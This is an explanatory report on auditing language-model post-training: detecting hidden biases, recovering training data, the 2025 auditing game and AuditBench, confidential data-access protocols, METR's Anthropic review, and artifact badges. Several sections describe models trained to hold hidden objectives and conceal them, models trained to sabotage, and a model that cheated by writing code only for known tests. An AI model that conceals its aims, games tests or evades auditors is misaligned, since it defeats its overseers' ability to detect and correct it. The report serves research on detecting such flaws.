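Auditors can look for less predictable biases by asking the same question twice with one detail changed. Qureshi describes a test of this kind on Claude in his introduction to an interview with Owain Evans. Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The comparison is good evidence of an undisclosed bias, but it doesn't show that Anthropic intended it.

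### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If the developer has also released the base model, an auditor can compare what happens inside the two networks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activity h in the middle layer and averaged the difference over all N samples:

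$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here i is the sample and j is the token's position. The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a large average difference means that training has pushed the model in the same direction regardless of what it reads. The researchers translated the difference into the words it most resembles. They also added it to the model's activations while the model answered unrelated questions. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes, and its difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began writing a baking manual.

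They tested the method on 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. An AI agent that saw the method's results and could ask each model five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no results from the models' internals did so for 39 per cent. The specific content was harder to identify. The first agent earned a high grade for detail on 30 per cent of the models, and the second on 1 per cent.

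The traces seem to arise because the training data is narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into an assistant left little or no trace. Most developers' post-training data covers many subjects, so this method would probably miss a few thousand biased examples in a large mixture.

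This method is better suited to a model that someone has taken from elsewhere and given a final, narrow round of training. The researchers could still read the traces of that round when they compared the final model with the original base model instead of the assistant it was built on. An auditor therefore needs at least one earlier version, but not every intermediate checkpoint.

### Recovering training examples from the weights

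Language models sometimes repeat their training data, so an auditor can see some of it without permission. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) exploited the fact that developers usually introduce the chat template only in post-training. They gave Ai2's OLMo 2 13B little more than the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write both the question and the answer. They collected a million samples this way and searched the model's roughly 939,000 SFT examples for the closest match to each.

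Barbero and colleagues measured closeness with an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One mathematics problem that OLMo wrote matched a training example except for small differences, such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice list. The embedding score was 0.986 out of 1, but a character-by-character comparison gave only 0.699, below the usual threshold for memorised text. They estimate that comparing characters would have undercounted the recovered data by at least a factor of ten.

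They also trained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 of these generated examples. On most of eight benchmarks, the resulting model came close to one trained on the original data, but on instruction-following it scored 50 per cent against 66. An auditor could therefore re-run the training with recovered text in place of the withheld data, though this would have the same weakness as any re-run on the released model's own answers.

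Reinforcement learning leaves similar traces. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the open re-runs of DeepSeek-R1's training, reproduced some of its training problems word for word. The probability it assigned to some of them had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵. The same measurement could help an auditor check whether a developer used a particular public dataset, provided the auditor also measures similar problems written after the model's release. Otherwise the increase might only show that the model has learned the general style of such problems.

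The main difficulty for an alignment audit is that the researchers could confirm these matches only because the training data for both models is public. When the data is private, an auditor gets plausible text but can't tell which of it reproduces training examples and which is fabricated. The experiments also recovered examples more often when they resembled many others, so a few hundred strange ones are probably among the least likely to appear. Neither experiment tried to recover preference pairs, for which an auditor would also need to know which answer the grader preferred. Recovered text is most useful for deciding what to ask the developer.

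### The 2025 auditing game

Researchers test how well auditors do overall by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to look for it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known of these auditing games, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran at Anthropic.

The researchers first wrote fictional documents claiming that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the biases. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, the researchers trained it not to admit to that aim.

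Four teams then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to expose the objective through conversation, and searches of the training data. The searches helped considerably because the data contained the documents that described the biases.

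No team had the weights without the data, as auditors of a partly closed release usually do. The game shows that chat access alone can be too little and that weights and data together can be enough. It doesn't show how the three successful teams would have done if Anthropic had withheld the data.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure in a similar way. A person working with an automated agent identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers had not trained those three models to hide their sabotage.

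### AuditBench

A game with human players is hard to repeat because players who already know the secret can't search for it again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the players with an AI agent and planted many flaws instead of one. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and opposition to AI regulation. They taught each behaviour to copies of Llama 3.3 70B using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive replies alone or a tougher method that also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

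The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool set. The table gives the results for some of the tools, averaged over all 56 models.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
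| Chat, plus records of scripted test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus many prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many samples in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of raw text with no chat template | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote varied prompts and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues class the three tools as black-box methods because none of them looks inside the network. However, two of them require the tester to change or remove the chat template, which an auditor can do with open weights but companies rarely allow for closed models.

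In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and no internal tool helped. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to identify the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder training against confession.

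The averages combine very different results for different kinds of model. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the tougher training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The model in the 2025 game had also learned about the biases from documents, so auditors might have found its objective harder to detect if it had come entirely from examples or rewards, as it would in most post-training.

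Sometimes the agent had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the known tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and the much stronger models now available might investigate better.

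Two features of the benchmark probably make its results better than those of a real audit would be. The researchers trained each behaviour in deliberately and narrowly, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually across a large dataset. All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a harmless model. A real auditor who made ten guesses about an ordinary model would have to decide whether any of them was true.

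### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor believes that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, searches for one and finds nothing. If the search would detect such a behaviour with probability d and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has one is now

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-d)}{0.1\,(1-d)+0.9}$$

If d is 58 per cent, the best tool's average, the chance falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If d is 22 per cent, which the agent achieved on the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent, so the auditor has learned very little.

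Repeating the search helps less than it seems to, because the runs are not independent. Ten independent runs, each with a 22 per cent chance of success, would find the behaviour 92 per cent of the time, but a given method finds some behaviours easily and others almost never. Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but succeeded in only 1 of 16 on one of the models that opposed AI regulation. An auditor learns more by switching to a different kind of search than by repeating the same one. For a backdoor with an unknown trigger, d may be close to zero for every method in the table.

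A positive finding is much stronger evidence than a negative one, because a single reproducible example of a hidden behaviour refutes the claim that the model has none, whatever the training data contained.

Testing the weights helps most with claims about behaviour, because an auditor can measure how often a model refuses, flatters or favours its developer under stated conditions. It helps much less with claims about design and origin. Recovered examples or internal traces can contradict a developer's account, for example if a model supposedly trained only on mathematics keeps producing political conversations. If nothing contradicts the account, confirming it still requires a check such as step-by-step replay. To test claims about what a whole training stage caused, an auditor needs the checkpoints from before and after it, and the weights can't show which private examples were responsible.

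An auditor checking a claim that a model lacks some flaw can at least measure how good the search for it is. If the weights are open, one team can plant flaws in copies of the released model, mixing the training examples that produce them into broader data so that the flaws are not too easy to find. A second team then searches the copies and the original without knowing which is which. If it finds 12 of 20 planted flaws and nothing in the original, the auditor can publish both results. The 60 per cent detection rate applies only to flaws like the planted ones, so the first team should include some that it expects the second to miss.

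## Giving auditors access to private data

An auditor needs to see a developer's private training data to find out which examples taught a model to refuse or to flatter. The developer can give the auditor access without publishing the data.

### The argument for confidential audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency alone isn't enough for people to judge how much to trust the leading AI companies. Some of the information an auditor needs is confidential for good reason, since details of a safeguard can help people break it and privacy law restricts some datasets. Much of the rest is hard for non-experts to understand. Companies also choose what to publish, so an outsider can't tell whether they softened or left out a bad result. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine private records and publish their conclusions,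 as financial auditors do.

They write mainly about closed models and note that only part of their framework applies to open-weight ones. The argument about confidential information still holds for post-training data, because downloading a model's weights doesn't give anyone the preference pairs it was trained on.

Their framework has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

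| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing, some internal information, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible already |
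| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, subsets of training data | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, full access to models and training data, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
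| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the time of writing, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, and their dates for reaching both levels assume large investments.

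An audit based only on a public recipe would fall below AAL-1, because the auditor has no internal documents and can't interview anyone. But an auditor with downloaded weights can examine the whole network, which Brundage and colleagues don't expect for closed models until AAL-3. A single level would describe such an audit badly, so the auditor should report access to the model separately from access to the company.

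AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors would normally see any training data. Even then, they assume that the part they see is representative and that the company isn't deceiving them.

### The reply from advocates of openness

Advocates of openness object that the public has to trust the auditor when an audit is confidential, whereas anyone can check open data. The researchers who traced weaker refusals to Ai2's preference pairs didn't need Ai2's permission, and anyone who doubts their result can search the same pairs.

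Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra is writing about loss of control, but the same difficulty affects an audit of preference data. Financial auditors can apply accounting rules that their readers also know, but two competent alignment auditors could read the same preference pairs and disagree about which ones reward flattery. A reader who sees only their conclusions can't judge who is right.

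The auditor's independence is another concern. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. It acknowledged that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for this work but says pooled or government funding would be better.

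The argument for openness is strongest for material that a developer could publish but hasn't, such as a grading rubric written by its own staff. It is weaker for private conversations or data under a restrictive licence, which may not be audited at all unless the audit is confidential.

### Ways to show data without publishing it

#### Reading on site

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and reads the data at the developer's office or on a computer the developer monitors. The agreement specifies what the auditor may read, which notes the auditor may take away, and who can demand changes to the report. Companies already do something similar before a merger, when a "clean team" reads the other company's confidential records but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

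The main difficulty is the time it takes to read the data. A team of two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks has about 1,100 hours. If they spent all of it reading preference pairs at two minutes each, they would finish 33,000, about an eighth of the pairs in Ai2's Dolci dataset. They would do better to read the grading instructions in full and only some of the pairs.

The auditor still has to trust that the files are complete and that the developer trained on them. The developer also has to trust the auditor to keep the data safe. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it considered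 both incidents near-misses.

#### Random samples

The auditor needs to read far fewer examples if they are a random sample. The developer numbers every example, the auditor picks numbers at random, and the developer hands over the matching examples.

A DPO config doesn't show whether the graders pushed the model towards refusing or complying, but an auditor can find out from a fairly small sample of the preference data. Suppose an auditor draws 400 pairs in which one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies, and the graders preferred the refusal in 228 of them. That is 57 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 52 to 62 per cent. The auditor can conclude, without seeing the rest of the data, that the graders favoured refusals.

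Finding those 400 pairs may be harder. If pairs on that subject make up 1 per cent of the dataset, an auditor would need to draw about 40,000 pairs at random to get 400 of them. It would take less work if the developer sorted the data by subject first. The auditor should then sample the other subjects too, in case the developer has misfiled unfavourable examples there.

This method has two weaknesses. The developer could alter an example after learning that the auditor had picked it. And, as *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) points out, outsiders can't recheck a selection if the auditor supplied the random numbers. They would have to trust that the auditor hadn't helped the developer choose a flattering sample.

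#### Queries that the developer runs

An auditor can also write a program and have the developer run it on the private data. The program might count how often graders preferred refusals, or carry out the search that Bhalla and colleagues used to predict what preference pairs would teach a model. The developer checks that the output won't reveal individual examples and sends back the result.

Having the developer run an audit program on the private data takes few resources and covers the whole dataset. But the auditor has to trust the developer to run the right program on the right data and report the result honestly. A zero-knowledge proof could remove some of that trust. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), an auditor sends a question about data and weights that the developer has committed to, and the developer proves that its answer is correct. But the method relies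 on proofs of full training, which are still impractical for large models.

A query also finds only what its author thought to count. For example, a count of refusals would have missed Dolci's pairs about fan fiction, so an auditor should also ask to read some examples.

#### Secure hardware

Secure hardware is a faster way to show that the developer ran the program it agreed on with the auditor. Some processors can set aside an area, called a secure enclave, whose contents the computer's owner can't read or change while a program runs. The developer loads the agreed program into the enclave with the encrypted data, and the chip signs a statement containing the program's hash. The auditor checks the signature and hash, then receives only the result.

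The auditor can keep test questions secret in the same way, so the developer can't prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues report that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this kind of mutual protection with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on NVIDIA's H100 chips, though only with small systems that weren't in production. To use it on a large post-training dataset, an auditor would probably have to pay for some engineering work as well as the computing.

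The developer and the auditor both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has found a flaw in the enclave. The signature also doesn't show where the data came from. A developer could load a cleaned-up dataset, and the chip would correctly confirm that the agreed program had run on that dataset.

#### Published hashes

A developer can deal with part of that problem by publishing hashes of its data before anyone asks to see it. Akgül and colleagues arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each example with a record of its source and licence, then combines the hashes two at a time until only one remains. This final hash commits the developer to the entire dataset. To show that one example belongs to a set of 10,000, the developer reveals the example and about 14 hashes, and the auditor uses them to recompute the final hash.

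The hashes take very little time to produce and little space to store. Karamuk and colleagues' software took 0.2 seconds to commit to 100,000 items on a laptop and used about 67 bytes for each. At that size, the list for all of Dolci's pairs would take up about 17 megabytes.

A matching hash shows that the data hasn't changed since the developer published the hash, but doesn't show that the developer trained on it. Hashes are stronger evidence if the developer publishes them before training, when it can't know which examples an auditor will ask about or which behaviours will cause concern. If it publishes them only after a complaint, it could have prepared a cleaner dataset first. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes commitments to both the data and the model's weights throughout training, so that a verifier can later check whether a given fragment was part of the run.

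### A worked example

Hashes work well with random sampling because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppose a developer has 10,000 private preference pairs about harmful requests. It says that its graders never preferred an answer that complied. The developer is willing to show an auditor 1,000 of the pairs. Karamuk and colleagues' protocol, NoCherry, would work as follows:

1. The auditor and developer agree on a name for the dataset, a sampling rate of 10 per cent, and a set of servers run by independent organisations.
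2. The developer computes a hash hᵢ of each pair. It then picks a secret random number sᵢ, called a salt, and publishes the hash of the two together:

$$c_i = H(\text{tag} \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, h_i)$$

Here H is the hash function, the tag is a fixed label, and the bars mean joining the pieces end to end. Without the salt, someone who guessed the text of a pair could hash it and look for a match in the list.

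3. The developer signs the list of 10,000 values and sends it to the servers, which record when it arrived.
4. A public randomness beacon, a network that releases a new random number every three seconds, decides the sample. The list names the beacon's current round, and the number released two rounds later determines which 1,000 pairs the developer has to reveal. Servers reject a list that arrives too late.
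5. The developer gives the auditor those pairs and their salts. The auditor recomputes every hash and counts any missing pair as a failure.
6. The auditor reads the pairs and looks for any in which the preferred answer complied.

The chance of missing every bad pair follows the same formula as for replaying random steps of Open-1B's training. For a sample of 1,000 pairs out of 10,000, it gives:

| Pairs that contradict the claim | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
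|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 41.0% |
| 10 | 65.1% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

The sample is therefore very likely to expose a widespread problem but will probably miss a single bad pair. A larger dataset makes little difference if the sampling rate stays at 10 per cent. These are only the chances of drawing a bad pair, which the auditor then has to recognise. That should be easy when the preferred answer explains how to make a weapon, but it could be very hard with data like Cloud and colleagues' lists of numbers, which passed on a teacher model's favourite animal.

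A low chance of detection can still discourage cheating if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a developer that cares only about its average result gains G when a bad pair goes unnoticed and loses R when the auditor finds it. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the developer gains nothing on average by cheating if R is at least nine times G.

#### Drawing again until the sample looks good

A dishonest developer could prepare five versions of the list with different salts, submit them all to get five different samples, and show the auditor only the best one. If the list has ten bad pairs, each sample has a 65.1 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance that all five do is 0.651⁵, or about 12 per cent, so the developer would have a sample with no bad pairs to show 88 per cent of the time.

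The agreed name prevents this. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, and the auditor requires a receipt from every server in the agreed set. After the draw, the auditor also asks the servers which list they hold, so the developer can't abandon an unlucky draw and start again under a new name. This works as long as at least one server is honest and the auditor insists on the original name.

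Karamuk and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for private benchmarks, and nobody has yet used the current version in production. In their tests with three servers on a local network, servers that accepted a list always agreed on which beacon number to use. They haven't measured how the protocol performs when the servers are far apart.

#### Pairs that the developer left out

The larger problem is that the developer chooses what goes on the list. If it leaves out 500 pairs that reward compliance, sampling the list will not reveal them. An auditor can compare the length of the list with the published settings. If a config gives a batch size of 128 and the training log shows 100 steps in one pass through the data, the developer used about 12,800 pairs, and a list of 10,000 is too short. This check would not detect the omission if the developer had replaced the bad pairs with the same number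 of harmless ones. To rule that out, the auditor needs evidence that the listed pairs were the ones used in training, such as a step-by-step replay of the run.

The public could check part of such an audit even if the pairs stayed confidential. Anyone with the servers' receipts could confirm that the beacon chose the sample after the developer had fixed the list. They would still have to trust the auditor's account of what the 1,000 pairs contained.

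### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent precedent for access to a developer's internal records is a study METR published in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study did not concern preference data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

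METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

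The agreement did let METR tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An auditor of post-training data should insist on the same rights. Otherwise a developer could remove every troubling example from the report without readers being able to tell.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a comment that the true figure might plausibly be higher. After seeing that version and other internal data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning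 threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

The case also shows how much control a developer can keep. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and other work, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment for the work, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

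The length of the study and the range of internal records resemble Brundage and colleagues' AAL-2, although METR examined a narrower question than a full audit would. Access has since widened. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. It also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

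### What the law requires

Developers can generally choose whether to give auditors their post-training data. The European Union and California both require AI developers to disclose information about their models, but neither gives independent auditors a general right to see the training data.

#### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation covering the training methods, the main design choices, what the model is meant to optimise, and the type, origin and selection of the data. This documentation would help an alignment auditor a great deal, but providers have to give it only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to a shorter set of documents.

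Many open-weight developers don't have to prepare either set. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights and information about the model's architecture and use are public. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A smaller open-weight model may therefore have less official documentation than a closed one.

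Open-source developers still have to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Developers must list their main sources of data and give information about models that generated synthetic data. An auditor might learn from the summary that another company's model wrote many of the example answers. The template doesn't require the answers themselves, the preference labels or the instructions given to graders.

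The Commission can demand information from providers and evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These experts might therefore see material that other auditors can't, under a duty of confidentiality. Researchers and hospitals can't use these powers on their own behalf.

The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with the timetable for high-risk AI systems. They would not give outside auditors access to training data.

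#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. All developers under the law must report serious safety incidents to the state.

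SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit or the release of any training data. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could make developers legally accountable for some published safety claims, though normally not for claims about flattery.

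A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, and it counts fine-tuning as training. The summary covers things like the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it includes personal information, so a developer could comply fully without revealing any preference pairs.

Outside auditors usually need a contract to see a developer's private data. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, and a hospital could do the same. Before signing, the hospital could ask the developer to publish hashes of its safety data and let an auditor chosen by the hospital read a random sample.

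## Grading an audit with artifact badges

Most people who rely on an alignment audit, such as the staff of a hospital that commissioned one, can't repeat the work themselves, and neither can most readers of computer science papers. Many conferences therefore ask volunteers to test the code and data behind a paper, called its artifacts, and put badges on the papers that pass. Auditors could use these badges to grade their findings, but a partly closed release can earn some badges without supporting the most important claims about alignment.

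### The five badges

The best-known badges are ACM's. The table follows ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), with the current names for the last two.

| Badge | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put relevant material in a permanent public archive | The material may be incomplete, and nobody needs to have run it |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Reviewers found the artifacts documented, relevant, complete as far as possible, and able to run | The public may not have access to them |
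| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | The artifacts are also documented and organised well enough for others to build on | Whether they give the paper's results |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts | Whether an error in the shared artifacts affected both teams |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' artifacts | Whether the authors' own code works |

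Under the conditions for the Functional badge, authors can leave out proprietary material, such as a model's private training data, if they document it and explain how to get it. They should also supply a stand-in for proprietary data so that reviewers can see the analysis work.

ACM swapped the meanings of the last two badges in 2020. Before then, a team that used the authors' artifacts had "replicated" a result, and a team that worked without them had "reproduced" it. Many other sciences used the words the other way round. The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), which sets standards for publishers and libraries, recommended that ACM follow the wider usage. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) announced the change for badges issued from mid-May that year.

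ACM described the change as relatively minor, but it still causes confusion. ACM's archived copy of the old policy mixes old and new definitions of the two terms. *AutoAppendix* (Kraßnitzer, 2024), a report on artifacts from the supercomputing conference SC24, still uses "Results Replicated" for work done with the authors' artifacts. An auditor who uses either word should also state which of the developer's files the audit relied on.

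### How a committee works

*Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali et al., 2025) describes the process at a large computer systems conference. Researchers with accepted papers choose which badges to apply for and list the claims that their artifacts support. The reviewers, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, first check that they can get the artifact running, then repeat the experiments and discuss any problems with the authors. Each artifact gets about three reviewers, who have had between 18 and 60 days, depending on the year.

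Other committees have less time. IISWC, a symposium on how programs use computer hardware, allowed one week between submission and decision in 2025. SC25's *AD/AE Process & Badges*, the rules for the 2025 supercomputing conference, gives reviewers eight working hours to reproduce a paper's results. Reviewers use a research cloud called Chameleon or machines lent by the authors, who can't ask them to pay for a commercial cloud. Authors may supply a smaller version of an experiment, but SC25 won't award it the Results Reproduced badge if the main results required about ten times as much time and computing.

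Committees allow reproduced results to differ somewhat from the published numbers. ACM requires the new results to fall within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and any difference must leave the paper's main claims intact. ACM SIGMOD, a database conference, looks for the same overall behaviour, such as one algorithm being much faster than another. Under the privacy conference PETS's rules, in secartifacts' *Badges*, a result within 5 per cent of the published value generally counts as reproduced, though reviewers can also consider whether the results agree qualitatively.

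A 5 per cent rule can mislead when an auditor applies it to refusal rates. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, and an auditor measures 94 per cent. The gap is about 4 per cent of the reported value, so the claim passes. But the measured failure rate is 6 per cent, three times the reported 2 per cent. For a safety claim, the auditor should set the tolerance on the failure rate before testing. The tolerance also has to allow for chance, since scores on small tests can change by more than 5 per cent from one random seed to the next.

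### How well the badges work

Published artifacts often fail when someone tries to use them. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years examining 744 papers on machine learning in computer security and found that only 298 had artifacts. They could run 46 per cent of these, and only 20 per cent of the code they tested gave the published results (summarised in Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*).

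In *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026) tried to run 100 packages from papers at the software engineering conference ICSE. After about 650 hours of work, they had 40 running fully, and 14 of those reproduced the original results. They also describe a package that had both the Available and Reusable badges but produced critical errors when a user tried to run it.

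Results Reproduced is a stricter badge, but artifacts with it can still be hard to use. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson tested 97 of them and managed to reuse 43 (*Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, 2026). About 12 per cent were impossible to find or lacked key parts. Of the rest, 27 per cent needed resources that might be hard to obtain and 22 per cent didn't run within an hour. The study measured ease of reuse, so it doesn't show that the original reviewers were wrong about the results.

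Competent reviewers can also disagree about which badge an artifact deserves. Kraßnitzer re-evaluated 18 of the 45 SC24 submissions that had applied for the highest badge on offer, and disagreed with the official reviewers on six, rating four higher and two lower. Some of the disagreement may be because Kraßnitzer had almost unlimited computing time and was mainly testing whether the software could be set up. Disagreement also arose because authors often hadn't made clear what results to expect.

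Participants at a workshop held alongside SC24 debated whether reviewers should repair a faulty artifact or only judge it (Keahey, Richardson et al., 2025, *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science*). Alignment auditors will face this question whenever a published config doesn't run. If they fix it, they are no longer testing exactly what the developer released, so they should report every change.

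From 2021 to 2025, 161 EuroSys papers earned the Available badge, 136 earned Functional and 75 earned Results Reproduced. The last figure is low partly because, on average, only 47 per cent of participating papers applied for Results Reproduced. About three quarters of applicants got it, excluding 2023, which D'Elia and colleagues treat as an outlier. A paper may therefore lack the badge only because its authors never applied.

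A paper can earn the badge even if reviewers checked only some of its experiments. EuroSys reviewers work from the authors' list of claims, and several have asked why the list left out parts of the paper that seemed important. If developers could also choose the claims for an alignment audit, one might include its model's refusal rate and leave out flattery.

AI agents could do some of the reviewers' work. Heye and colleagues' tool set up 28 per cent of the security artifacts that people had been able to run, and the latest models would probably do better. But agents can't supply data that a developer has withheld.

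### Badges awarded after publication

Few of these committees are likely to examine a post-training release. Machine learning conferences don't run artifact evaluations of this kind, according to D'Elia and colleagues. Many developers also publish their recipes in technical reports or on web pages without submitting them to a conference.

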